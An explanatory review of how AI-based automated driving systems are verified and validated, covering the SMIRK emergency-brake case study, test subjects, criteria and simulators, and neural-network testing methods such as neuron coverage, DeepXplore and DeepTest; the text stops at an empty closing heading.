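# Verification and validation of AI in automated driving: what published studies test and by which criteria

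## What do verification and validation mean for a car that drives with AI?

Engineers use verification and validation to establish that a product is fit for use. Verification checks whether the product meets its specification, the written statement of what it has to do, while validation checks whether it serves its intended purpose. For example, an emergency brake can pass verification because it stops the car in every situation its specification lists, but fail validation because the specification leaves out cyclists.

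Carmakers arrange verification and validation along a V. The left arm runs down from the requirements through the architecture and design to the code, and the right arm runs up from tests of small pieces of code to tests of the finished product. *Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems* (Shetiya, Vyas and Renukuntla, 2024) uses "validation" only for the link across the top, where acceptance tests check the product against the original requirements, and counts the lower links as verification. ISO 26262, a central standard for the safety of electronics in cars, follows the same V. According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018), the standard's underlying principle is that rigorous enough development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The standard lists 83 methods for achieving that rigour in software and assumes that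 engineers have a complete specification to check against.

Much of the software in a car that drives with AI has no such specification. It consists of neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these weights by adjusting them until the network's outputs fit a large collection of examples.

### Nobody can fully specify "pedestrian"

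Specifying a car that brakes for pedestrians eventually requires defining what a pedestrian is. Formal verification needs a mathematically precise statement of correct behaviour, and *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) raised the question of what that statement would be for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. *CAMUS* (2019) reported that there was still no exact characterisation of what a pedestrian looks like, least of all one that holds across weather, light and camera angle. According to Salay and Czarnecki, the difficulty arises because rules can only partly capture human categories such as "pedestrian", and examples have to supply the rest.

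Salay and Czarnecki reject treating a training set as a specification, because a specification covers every possible input and a training set is a finite list of examples. The set may also be unrepresentative, dangerous cases tend to be rare in it, and real traffic may drift away from it over time. Training does not count as verification either, because it makes the network fit those same examples, as far as the model and the learning algorithm allow.

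Reading the program does not help much either. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) found that source-code reviews and exhaustive code-coverage tests, both part of ISO 26262, do not suit neural networks. Salay and Czarnecki weighted each verification and testing method in the standard by how strongly the standard recommends it, then calculated the share that remains usable. Without a specification, about half of the verification and half of the testing remain usable, even if engineers can interpret the implementation. With a specification but an uninterpretable implementation, 97% of the testing and only 26% of the verification remain usable. They did not score the case where both the specification and an interpretable implementation are missing, which is usual for a pedestrian detector.

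In practice, engineers replace the missing specification with a data set and a required score. For example, the network must find 93% of the pedestrians in a set of labelled images. Checking that score looks like verification, but the score indicates how the network will perform on the road only if the images resemble what the car will encounter there. Whether they do is a question of validation, so the two are hard to separate here.

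Engineers can write the specification for the car instead of the perception network, so that they don't have to define a pedestrian pixel by pixel. With the toolkit in *VERIFAI* (2019), they run the perception component as part of a complete simulated system and check a rule about that system, for instance that the car keeps its distance from other road users.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) documents a small example in unusual detail. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency brake that a Swedish research project built for a driving simulator and published as open source. Its top requirement is that the car brakes if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, and only then. The developers limited this requirement to a specific set of conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. SMIRK is for single-lane country roads between open fields, on a clear day, at up to 70 km/h, with no other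 traffic and at most one upright pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line. To represent pedestrians, the developers chose eight figures from the simulator's catalogue, including a child and a male construction worker. Within this domain, "pedestrian" is close to being defined, but the domain excludes nearly everyone who uses a real road.

### From a camera image to the brakes

Most driving software is a modular stack, a chain of separate parts. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes its typical form. Suppose a person steps off the kerb in front of the ego vehicle, the car that the software drives. A camera records an image. A neural network in the perception module marks the part of the image containing the person and labels it "pedestrian". Other software in the module combines this result with measurements from radar and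 from lidar, a sensor that scans the surroundings with laser light. The planning module estimates where the person will be next, chooses to give way, and computes a trajectory that stops the car in time. The control module turns the trajectory into a braking command and sends it over the car's internal data network to the electronic unit that operates the brakes.

SMIRK has a shorter chain. When its radar detects an object ahead, SMIRK calculates the time to collision, which for an object straight ahead is the distance divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If that time is below four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a neural network that looks for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, compares the image with the training data and rejects unfamiliar objects. A few hand-written rules follow, such as one that rejects objects in the air. If the object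 passes every check, SMIRK brakes with full force.

An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one learned model. Engineers train it on recordings that pair sensor data with the right driving response, and it then turns new sensor data directly into a path or steering and braking commands. A modular stack produces a list of detected objects, so a tester can see when a pedestrian is missing from it. A pure end-to-end model produces no such list, so the tester can judge only the path or the commands.

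### Who is driving

SAE International, an association of engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels by how the work is divided between human and machine. At Level 0, the human does all the driving, and the system at most gives warnings or intervenes briefly. A Level 1 system either steers or controls the speed, and a Level 2 system does both under the driver's supervision. A Level 3 system drives by itself under the conditions it was designed for, called its operational design domain, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. A Level 4 system doesn't need a person on standby within its domain, and a Level 5 system has no restricted domain. Systems at Levels 0 to 2 are called driver-assistance systems, and those at Levels 3 to 5 are called automated driving systems. A UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026, UN News reported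 in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

The boundaries between levels are not always clear. Tang and colleagues put automatic emergency braking at Level 0, SMIRK's developers put theirs at Level 1, and SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) allows for crash-avoidance features in vehicles at any level. For testing, the driver's role matters more than the assigned level. In their hazard analysis, SMIRK's developers rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can still brake, but rated braking for a pedestrian who is not there as barely controllable because the driver has no chance to counteract it. The reasoning about the missed pedestrian does not hold at Level 4, where there is no driver to brake.

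### What a study can test

The test subject of a study, meaning the thing it tests, can be as small as a data set. SMIRK's developers, for example, checked that their images showed pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres. A single network, such as the one that detects pedestrians, is a larger subject, and a module, such as that network together with the anomaly detector and the hand-written rules, is larger still. A driver-assistance system includes everything from the sensors to the brakes but performs only part of the driving. A full stack performs all of the driving. Apollo, which the Chinese company Baidu develops, and Autoware, from Nagoya University, are open-source full stacks that many researchers can run. The largest subject is a fleet, which is all the vehicles on the road with the same system, together with their crash record. Researchers have studied some of these subjects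 much more than others.

### What counts as passing

Studies also differ in their test criteria, the rules used to judge a subject or the tests themselves. SMIRK has an example of each of the three kinds of criteria.

An oracle is the criterion that decides whether a test run passed or failed. A scenario describes a road, its conditions and the behaviour of other road users over time. SMIRK's developers simulated 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course, and their oracle was whether SMIRK started to brake. It did so in all 25, at the first possible camera frame, but the developers also recorded two collisions. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second. That left about one second, and the car had barely slowed when it struck the pedestrian. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and braking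 cut the car's speed from 11 to 3 metres per second before the impact. SMIRK therefore passed all 25 runs when judged on whether it started to brake, but would have passed only 23 if the oracle had been whether it avoided a collision.

A coverage criterion measures how much of the subject, or of its possible situations, the tests have exercised. The developers varied the pedestrian's starting position, distance from the car, appearance, speed and direction, as well as the car's speed. With a few values for each of these six parameters, there are 2,430 combinations. To avoid running them all, the developers aimed for pairwise coverage, in which every pair of values from different parameters occurs in at least one scenario, and arrived at their 25 scenarios. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes this coverage as complete, but 25 scenarios cannot cover all 30 pairs of the six appearances and five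 directions. Only one scenario in the published list has a pedestrian coming straight towards the car, and it is the one that ended in a collision at almost full speed.

An acceptance criterion is a threshold that the evidence as a whole must meet. SMIRK's developers set several, including that the software may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and raise at most one false alarm per thousand images within 80 metres. On images that nobody had used during development, the network alone missed only 0.18% of pedestrians but failed the second criterion, with about two false alarms per thousand images. Adding the anomaly detector raised misses to 3.2% but cut false alarms to 0.15 per thousand, so the module as a whole met both limits.

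### Offline and closed-loop tests

Those image tests were offline tests, also called open-loop tests. The system under test receives recorded or generated inputs, and its output does not affect later inputs. If the network misses the pedestrian in one image, the next image does not change. In SMIRK's image collection, the ego vehicle stayed still while only the pedestrians moved.

In a closed-loop test, the actions of the system under test move the vehicle, which changes the system's next inputs. If it brakes, the pedestrian grows more slowly in the images that follow, and if it reacts late, it has less distance left for every later reaction. SMIRK's 25 scenarios were closed-loop tests.

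What counts as an error can differ between the two. In the offline tests, the developers counted a detection as correct only if the overlap between the network's box and the true box around the pedestrian was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. A box that was too small around a real child counted as a false alarm, though the developers point out that the car would be right to brake for that child.

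### From a model on a computer to the public road

Closed-loop tests need an environment that reacts to the car. Engineers usually start with a simulated environment and replace it piece by piece with real parts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines the stages from model-in-the-loop to test track, which come before road tests.

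| Stage | Real parts | Simulated parts |
|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | None; an abstract version of the algorithm runs on an ordinary computer | Vehicle, sensors, road and traffic |
| Software-in-the-loop | Program code, which can be close to the final version | Vehicle, sensors, road and traffic |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The final hardware of one vehicle subsystem, with its final software | The rest of the vehicle, road and traffic |
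| Vehicle-in-the-loop | A complete vehicle on a test bed or track | Surroundings and traffic |
| Test track | Vehicle and closed road, often with dummies as road users | None, or artificial signals to the sensors |
| Public road | Everything | None |

In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, as Shetiya and colleagues describe it, a simulator generates camera images, lidar points and radar data for an imaginary street and feeds them to a real car. The car's driving system responds with real steering and braking, such as braking hard for a simulated pedestrian, and the simulator updates the street to match.

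Simulators also need verification and validation. In the European Commission's definitions, verifying a simulation model means determining how far it complies with its requirements and specifications, and validating it means determining how accurately it represents the real world for its intended use. The reality gap is any difference between what happens in simulation and what happens in the corresponding real situation. One likely source of such a gap in SMIRK is that its developers gave all simulated pedestrians the same radar signature and all other objects a simple spherical one. They acknowledge that more elaborate signatures might have changed the results. SMIRK has run only in simulation, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

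## Which subjects do published studies test?

Most published studies test either a complete driving system or its perception module. Tang and colleagues collected 181 papers from January 2015 to June 2022 and found that 54% tested a whole system and 22% tested perception. Planning and control each had fewer papers. Other reviews report quite different proportions, partly because reviewers disagree about what counts as a whole system.

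### Three ways to sort the field

The 2018 review by Borg and colleagues is now mostly of historical interest. They sorted 64 papers by the problem each raised, such as the opacity of neural networks, and by the type of solution each proposed, such as mathematical proof or better test cases. Most of the 29 papers published between 2002 and 2007 dealt with neural networks in adaptive flight controllers, while most of the 25 published between 2013 and 2016 were about cars. They found that no paper proposed a solution for writing requirements or for fitting a network into the rest of a machine. They did not sort the papers by test subject, so a method for an aircraft and a method for a car's camera can fall under the same heading.

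Tang and colleagues group studies by what they test, with one group for whole systems and one for each module: sensing, perception, planning and control. They use "automated driving system" for every level of automation, so an emergency brake that backs up an attentive driver can fall in the same group as a driverless taxi. They also list the end-to-end model as a fifth module, although it does the work of perception, planning and control together and can steer a car on its own.

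Song, Ye and colleagues (2025) had the same difficulty in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, a review of 91 studies that use generative AI (AI that produces new text, images or other content) to test driving systems. They list Chauffeur, a network that predicts steering angles, as a complete system for two of the studies and as a lane-keeping function for two others.

A third scheme classifies by method. *A Survey of Validation and Verification Methods for AI-Based Vehicle Functions* (Aslandere and Durak, 2025) distinguishes synthetic environments, data-oriented methods that rely on statistics, and methods aimed at the deep-learning algorithm alone. This helps engineers decide which tools to build or buy, but only the last category identifies a subject. A synthetic environment can supply images to a single network or surround a complete car with traffic, and these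 two kinds of test assess different things.

### What testers say they test

*Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 105 papers and surveys 100 people who test automated driving systems, about 60 of them from research institutes. Eighty respondents worked on modular stacks and 20 on end-to-end models. Respondents who knew both had to pick one, so the survey may undercount people with experience of end-to-end models.

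Of the 80 who worked on modular stacks, 60 tested individual modules and 41 tested complete stacks, including 21 who did both. Among the 60, 42 tested perception, 39 planning and 16 control. Almost as many therefore tested planning as perception, whereas Tang and colleagues found 23 techniques for testing perception and only eight for planning. Timing may explain part of the difference, since the papers they reviewed stop in mid-2022. It is also possible that companies and laboratories routinely test planning without publishing much about it.

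Of the 41 people who tested complete stacks, 37 used black-box tests, which examine only inputs and outputs. Of the 20 who worked on end-to-end models, 13 used black-box tests, 10 used tests with partial access to the model's internals, and none reported tests with full access. Sixteen of the 20 tested speed control, 11 tested steering and eight tested the planned trajectory.

Industry and academia differ in where they test, but the published figures need careful interpretation. Liao and colleagues report that 52.73% of industry practitioners focus on real-world testing and 62.30% of academic researchers use simulators. In a sample of 100, those percentages fit only 29 out of 55 and 38 out of 61, which cannot be the numbers of practitioners and researchers because 55 and 61 add up to more than 100. More likely, 55 respondents tested in the real world, 29 of them from industry, and 61 used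 simulators, 38 of them from academia. If so, about seven in ten practitioners tested in the real world, compared with just over four in ten researchers, while around six in ten of each group used simulators. The main difference would then be access to vehicles. Liao and colleagues suggest cost and safety as the likely reasons.

Their sample probably also leans towards open-source work. They recruited through their own contacts and by sending 5,200 emails to people who had contributed to related projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

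### Why the counts do not add up to a total

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) records what was tested in 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the reality gap.

| Test subject | Studies |
|---|---|
| No driving function; the study examines a simulator, test bench or traffic model, or compares human drivers | 89 |
| Camera perception, mostly object detectors | 40 |
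| Complete driving system (29 modular, 8 end-to-end, 1 undisclosed) | 37 |
| Vehicle control, including lane keeping or changing (11), adaptive cruise control (10) and automatic emergency braking (6) | 36 |
| Planning and trajectory prediction | 18 |
| Lidar perception | 17 |
| Radar perception | 7 |
| Localisation | 5 |
| Agents that reason with a large language model or another foundation model | 3 |
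| Perception with several kinds of sensor combined | 2 |

Some studies have more than one subject, so the rows add up to 254. Complete driving systems are a subject in 16% of the 235 studies, far below the 54% that Tang and colleagues found. A collection of studies about the reality gap naturally includes many that examine the simulator itself, so the lower share does not mean that tests of complete systems have become rarer.

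Adding the counts together would not give a better picture of the field. Liao and colleagues' percentages refer to people, while the other two reviews count papers. Some papers, such as a hardware-in-the-loop study by Brogle and colleagues, are in both of those reviews. The reviewers also define their categories differently. Tang and colleagues discuss a test platform for automatic emergency braking under whole-system testing, whereas Lambertenghi and colleagues count emergency braking as vehicle control.

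### What the recurring names stand for

Behind these categories is a fairly small set of named subjects, which differ enormously in how much of the driving they do.

The simplest subject is a network that only steers. DAVE-2, which the chipmaker Nvidia published in 2016, turns an image from a front-facing camera into a steering command. Chauffeur, Autumn, Epoch, Rambo and several similar networks come from a public competition that the online school Udacity held using images from 2016. None of these networks controls braking or selects which way to turn at a junction. They are still popular with researchers. In the 91 studies that Song and colleagues reviewed, Chauffeur appears four times, as often as Apollo, a full driving system.

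openpilot, from the company Comma.ai, is a Level 2 driver-assistance system. It keeps the car in the middle of its lane, adjusts its speed to the traffic and warns of collisions. Owners can install it in more than 120 models of car with some extra hardware. That flexibility causes trouble of its own. According to a study that Tang and colleagues summarise, about 31% of 235 openpilot bugs concerned the interface with particular car models, more than concerned planning and control (26%).

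Apollo and Autoware are full stacks, so testing either one means testing many programs. According to one analysis, Apollo contains 28 neural networks, some of which feed their outputs into others. Ordinary code filters out invalid results and compensates for some of the networks' weaknesses. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis...*, cite a comparison in which individual functions were easier to replace in Autoware, while Apollo passed large amounts of data between modules with less delay. They run Apollo on real electric cars that Baidu donated, made by the Chinese brand Hongqi.

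Pylot is a modular research platform that the University of California, Berkeley, released in 2021. It lets researchers study the trade-off between accuracy and delay, for instance when a more accurate pedestrian detector is slower.

Another group of subjects exists only in simulation. The CARLA Leaderboard is a competition in which driving agents must handle difficult scenarios in CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving. Researchers borrow agents from it, including TransFuser++, NEAT and InterFuser, which are all learned models. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and Tonella (2025) explain in *PCLA* that developers of test methods usually want a ready-trained agent and choose these because they perform well in the competition.

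The drivers that come with a simulator are simpler still. BeamNG.AI, in the simulator BeamNG, can follow a path, and a controller built into CARLA calculates the steering, throttle and braking needed to reach target positions. These drivers are convenient for trying out a test method, but nobody proposes using them in a real car.

### Old versions and a discontinued simulator

Driving software such as Apollo keeps changing, so its name alone does not identify exactly what a study tested. Tang and colleagues describe Apollo 7.0.0 and openpilot 0.8.12, the versions current in December 2021. That code is now five years old, and developers may since have fixed any faults found in it or added new ones.

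A simulator can become outdated before the driving system does. Many researchers connected Apollo to LGSVL, a detailed simulator from the electronics company LG. LG suspended active development from 1 January 2022, and LGSVL depends on a cloud service that is no longer supported. Some researchers keep it running by hosting SORA-SVL, a substitute for that service, on their own machines. Of the four Apollo studies in Song and colleagues' review, three used LGSVL, and two of those relied on SORA-SVL.

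This also affects the test methods. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) gives the example of AVFuzzer and BehAVExplor, two programs that search for scenarios in which a driving system fails. Both run on LGSVL but describe scenarios differently. To compare them on a current system, researchers first have to move both to another simulator.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues described the CARLA simulator in 2025 as actively maintained, and 14 of the 91 studies in Song and colleagues' review used it. The newest version that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues list is 0.9.15, but the CARLA Leaderboard still required 0.9.10, so an agent written for that competition did not run in the newer version without changes.

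### Why researchers choose these subjects

Open code is the most obvious reason to test a system such as Apollo. If Apollo hits a simulated cyclist, researchers can check the messages between its modules to see whether the perception module failed to detect the cyclist or the planning module failed to respond to a correct detection. They may be unable to find the cause of the same crash in a closed product.

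A working link to a simulator matters just as much, since building that link can take longer than the experiment. Comparison with earlier work matters too, because to show that a new method finds more failures than an old one, researchers need to run both on the same subject. This helps to explain why some of them keep a discontinued simulator running. Cost also discourages road tests, which need a car, sensors, a track and people to supervise, whereas a steering network needs only a collection of images and a full stack in a simulator needs some powerful computers.

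These are sensible reasons, but none of them has much to do with how closely the subject resembles the systems that the public uses.

### Do results on open systems apply to commercial ones?

The best argument that results from open-source driving systems apply to commercial ones is that commercial systems, if built from the same code, may well share some of its faults. Tang and colleagues note that companies have widely adopted Apollo, Autoware and openpilot, and Baidu runs a robotaxi service under the name Apollo Go.

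A common origin is weak evidence that a result for the public version of Apollo also holds for the taxis. The taxis may share the name without running the public version or using the same trained networks and sensors. Even two installations of the public version can behave differently. Cheng, Li and colleagues stress that Apollo's behavior in a real car depends on the car's response, the onboard computer, the communication between components and the configuration, so they record these conditions with each run. Applying a result to a different company's product requires at least as much context as applying it to another Apollo car.

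How well a result carries over to other systems probably also depends on the kind of result. The many interface bugs in openpilot come from supporting more than 120 car models, a problem that a carmaker with a few models of its own largely avoids. Other systems are more likely to have similar planning faults, because every modular stack has to decide when to give way. Methods should carry over better than numbers. A program that searches for dangerous scenarios can be used to test another system, but the share of scenarios in which Apollo 7.0.0 crashed applies only to that version in the simulator used.

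A direct check would be to run the same tests on an open system and a closed one, but few researchers can do this. Of the 37 studies of complete driving systems that Lambertenghi and colleagues found, only one tested a system with an undisclosed architecture.

Researchers can more easily check whether a result holds across several open systems, and two recent tools help them do so. The first, PCLA, by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, lets users run Leaderboard agents outside the competition's software. Within the competition, users can set the number of vehicles and pedestrians but not where they appear or what they do, so they cannot easily make a pedestrian step out at a chosen moment. With PCLA, users build their own scene in CARLA and name an agent, a vehicle and a route. On request, the agent returns its throttle, steering and brake commands for the next frame. Users can switch to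 another agent by changing only the name.

Of the nine agents PCLA offers, four come from the project behind TransFuser++, four from NEAT and one from InterFuser. The same research group developed TransFuser++ and NEAT, so a result that holds for all nine agents covers the work of only two groups, both of which designed for the same competition.

Drivora, the tool by Cheng, Briand and Zhou, connects 12 driving systems to CARLA, including modular stacks, end-to-end models and systems based on vision-language models, which process images and text together. It also includes five published test methods and a common scenario format, so researchers can combine any of the methods with any of the systems. In demonstration runs, one of the vision-language systems stood still for a long time because it had mistaken a speed-limit sign for a stop sign. In another run, the same driving system controlled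 three cars at once and they blocked one another, a failure that a test with a single ego vehicle could not have revealed.

With Drivora, researchers can find out which failures many systems share and which occur in only one. Cheng, Briand and Zhou have so far published only demonstrations and leave a systematic comparison to future work. That comparison would still be limited to one simulator and to systems that researchers can download.

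## How is a single neural network tested?

Developers usually test a neural network by running it on held-out data (labelled examples not used in training) and comparing its outputs with the labels. The result of this offline test depends heavily on how they divide the data. Two video frames recorded a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a good score may only mean that the network has memorised that street. Holding out whole drives is safer, preferably drives from places that do not appear in the training set.

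### How a detector gets its score

A network that detects pedestrians draws boxes on an image. Precision is the share of those boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real pedestrians that the network finds:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

TP is the number of true positives (correct detections), FP the number of false positives (false alarms) and FN the number of false negatives (misses). Suppose the test images show 100 pedestrians and the network draws 95 boxes, 90 of them correct. Its precision is 90/95, or about 95%, and its recall is 90/100, or 90%.

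A box is correct if its intersection over union, the overlap measure from SMIRK's image tests, is high enough. If the network's box and the true box are both 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the network's box is 10 pixels too far to the left, they share 3,000 of the 5,000 pixels they cover together, which gives 0.6. This box is correct under SMIRK's limit of 0.5, but under a limit of 0.75 it counts as a false alarm and the pedestrian counts as missed.

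A detector also attaches a confidence to each box, and developers choose the confidence at which a box counts. Lowering it raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision combines all these possible settings into one number. It is the area under the curve that shows precision *p* at each level of recall *r*. Mean average precision is its mean over all *C* classes of object, such as cars, cyclists and pedestrians:

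$$AP = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr \qquad mAP = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} AP_c$$

Studies usually score a network that only steers by its mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between its steering angles and those of a human driver.

### What an average hides

Mean average precision is convenient for ranking detectors, its main use in public benchmarks, but much less helpful for deciding whether a detector is good enough for a car. Suppose a detector has an average precision of 0.90 for each of nine classes and 0.30 for wheelchair users. Its mean is 0.84, the same as for a detector that scores 0.84 in every class.

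Recall within a single class has the same weakness. If a detector finds 931 of 950 pedestrians in full view but only 20 of 50 who are partly hidden behind parked cars, its overall recall is still 95%. Recall doesn't reflect distance or danger either. A child missed at 15 metres counts as much as an adult missed at 150, and a person missed behind a fence counts as much as one missed in the car's lane. It also doesn't show whether the misses are consecutive. A detector that misses a pedestrian in every tenth frame has the same recall as one that misses the same pedestrian in ten consecutive frames out of a hundred, but the second leaves the car much less time to brake.

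Developers can avoid some of this by scoring each group separately. SMIRK's limits, for example, applied to misses within 50 metres and false alarms within 80. But the groups quickly become small. If a network finds 20 of 50 hidden pedestrians, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%. A separate limit for hidden pedestrians is therefore useful only if the test set contains many of them.

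### Neuron coverage

Even a large test set may leave parts of a network unused. Programmers have long checked for this in ordinary software by measuring code coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) showed why this does not work for a network. Ten random road images were enough to run every line of code in each of three steering networks. Those lines only multiply and add, so running them all does not test everything the network has learned, which is stored in its weights.

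They proposed measuring neurons instead. A neuron is a small computing unit that combines the numbers it receives from other neurons into one output. Neuron coverage is the share of all neurons *N* whose output exceeds a threshold *t* for at least one input *x* in the test set *T*:

$$NC(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : out(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

Consider a network with four neurons, whose outputs range from 0 to 1, and a test set of two images:

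| Neuron | Output for image 1 | Output for image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, image 1 activates only neuron A, so coverage is 25%. Image 2 also activates B and raises coverage to 50%. With a threshold of 0, image 1 alone reaches 75% and image 2 adds nothing. A coverage figure means little without its threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the unaltered test images of its eight networks gave an average coverage of about 86% with a threshold of 0 and about 1% with a threshold of 0.75.

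*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) describes the main later criteria, which use more of the information in each output. K-multisection coverage divides the range of each neuron's outputs into *k* sections and measures the share of sections that the tests reach. With four equal sections per neuron, the example has 16 sections. Image 1 reaches four of them and image 2 reaches one more, for B, so coverage is 5/16, or 31%. Neuron boundary coverage counts outputs outside the range seen in training, and strong activation coverage counts only those above it. Top-k coverage counts the neurons whose outputs are among the *k* highest in their layer. In the example, both images cover only A when *k* = 1.

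Surprise adequacy measures how unusual a test image is compared with the training data. Testers record the outputs of many neurons for every training image and for the test image. They then either estimate how likely the test image's pattern of outputs would be among the training images, or calculate its distance from the training patterns. A snowy street should have a high surprise value for a network trained only on images from California. Surprise has no fixed maximum, so to get a coverage criterion, testers set a lower and an upper bound, divide the range between them into buckets, and count how many buckets contain at least one test image.

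### DeepXplore: letting networks check one another

Two tools from 2017, DeepXplore and DeepTest, popularized neuron coverage by using it to generate test images. Both are now mainly of historical interest because the driving networks they tested were small steering networks trained on Udacity's road images.

DeepXplore needs several networks that do the same job, and its oracle is disagreement. It starts from a seed image that all the networks handle alike and changes the pixels step by step to increase this sum:

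$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] + \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

*F<sub>k</sub>(x)[c]* is network *k*'s confidence that image *x* belongs to class *c*, the class that all the networks originally predicted. The first two terms favor images for which one randomly chosen network, *j*, stops predicting *c* while the others still predict it. The last term, *f<sub>n</sub>(x)*, is the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet, so increasing it raises neuron coverage. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative weights of the terms.

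Pei and colleagues applied this to three variants of DAVE-2 and allowed only changes that made the whole image lighter or darker. In runs with 2,000 seed images, they found 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 images that exposed a difference for the three networks. In one case, a network correctly steered left for the original image but steered right, into a guard rail, for a slightly darker copy. All three networks had an accuracy above 99.9%, which Pei and colleagues defined as one minus the mean squared error, so a good average score did not rule out serious errors under ordinary changes of light. Disagreement is an incomplete oracle, however, because it does not show which network is wrong and misses any mistake that all of them share.

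The contribution of neuron coverage to these results is less clear. Pei and colleagues tested its effect separately only on handwritten digits. In the first of three runs, including coverage in the sum raised the average distance between the generated images and their seeds from 238 to 283, but lowered the number of disagreements from 871 to 776. The other two runs also produced greater distances and fewer disagreements. Pei and colleagues interpret the greater distance as greater diversity, but the images could all have moved away from their seeds in a similar direction.

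Full neuron coverage was also easy to reach. Starting from 12 road images, DeepXplore took about 12 seconds on a laptop to cover every neuron in the driving networks outside the fully connected layers, where some neurons are very hard to activate. Full coverage is therefore hardly a reason to stop testing.

### DeepTest: the same road in the rain

DeepTest needs only one network, because it uses a metamorphic relation as its oracle. Such a relation states how a program's output should change when its input changes in a known way, so a tester can find errors without knowing the right answer for every input. *DeepRoad* (2018), about a later tool for steering networks, gives the general form:

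$$p(f_I(i)) = f_O(p(i))$$

Here *p* is the program, *i* an input, *f<sub>I</sub>* the change to the input and *f<sub>O</sub>* the expected change to the output. For a program that calculates sines, sin(−*x*) must equal −sin(*x*) for every *x*. For a steering network, *f<sub>I</sub>* could add rain to the image and *f<sub>O</sub>* could leave the steering angle unchanged.

Requiring exactly the same angle would be too strict, since a car can follow a road safely at slightly different angles. *DeepTest* (2017) therefore sets a tolerance:

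$$(\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda \cdot MSE_{orig}$$

The human driver's angle for image *i* is θ̂<sub>i</sub>, and the network's angle for the altered image is θ<sub>ti</sub>. *MSE<sub>orig</sub>* is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered images, and the tester chooses λ. The relation now compares the network's angle for the altered image with a human label rather than with another output of the network.

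DeepTest's developers applied nine kinds of change to images for Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch: brightness, contrast, blur, shifting, scaling, shearing, rotation, fog and rain. A guided search also combined changes and kept those that raised neuron coverage. The number of errors depended heavily on λ:

| Change | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single simple changes | 23,391 | 330 | 3 |
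| Fog | 9,018 | 4,448 | 2,801 |
| Rain | 6,133 | 741 | 63 |
| Guided combinations | 1,148 | 820 | 597 |

The developers chose a tolerance of λ = 5, which gives 6,339 errors. They checked the images by hand and judged 130 of these to be false alarms. The Rambo network in fog accounts for 4,112 of the errors, almost two thirds, so the total mostly reflects one network's weakness in fog. The evidence for that weakness is convincing, because most of the fog errors remain when the tolerance is doubled, while almost all the errors from simple changes disappear.

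With the tolerance set at λ = 1, even an unaltered image fails if the network's squared error on it is above average, so many of the 23,391 errors may not result from altering the images. The tolerance is also looser for less accurate networks. Epoch's error on the original images was twice Rambo's, 0.10 against 0.05, so its squared deviation could be twice as large. If these errors are in DeepTest's scaled units, in which 1 stands for the maximum steering angle of 25 degrees, λ = 5 lets Epoch deviate by almost 18 degrees. A limit based on the road would make more sense, such as the largest error that still keeps the car in its lane at a given speed.

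### When the relation is false

A metamorphic relation is an assumption about driving, and a tester can easily apply it where it does not hold. If software rotates an image by 30 degrees, the road points in a different direction and the old steering angle may be wrong. Fog can become so thick that no angle is right and the car should slow down or stop. Mirroring an image should reverse the steering angle on an empty road, but on a road with traffic it also puts the car on the wrong side.

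DeepTest uses a filter to address the problem with rotation. It counts errors from a simple change only if the network's mean squared error over all images with that change stays close to its error on the originals. The filter removes changes that make the original steering angle wrong, but it also removes changes that the network handles badly on nearly all images. If a slight blur ruined nearly every prediction, the filter would discard blur as a test. DeepTest does not apply the filter to fog, rain or guided combinations, so those counts are hard to compare with the counts for simple changes.

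Some altered images were unusable. DeepTest's strongest contrast setting triples every pixel value, so any value above a third of full brightness becomes the maximum. Harel-Canada and colleagues later ran both tools and found many completely white images that still had the original image's steering label. Nobody could steer correctly from such an image, so a wrong angle does not show a fault in the network.

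In DeepTest, retraining Epoch with some of the altered fog and rain images reduced its mean squared error on other fog images from 0.18 to 0.10, and slightly reduced its error on the original images. This shows that the network could learn to cope with this artificial fog, but not how it would perform in real fog.

### The case against neuron coverage

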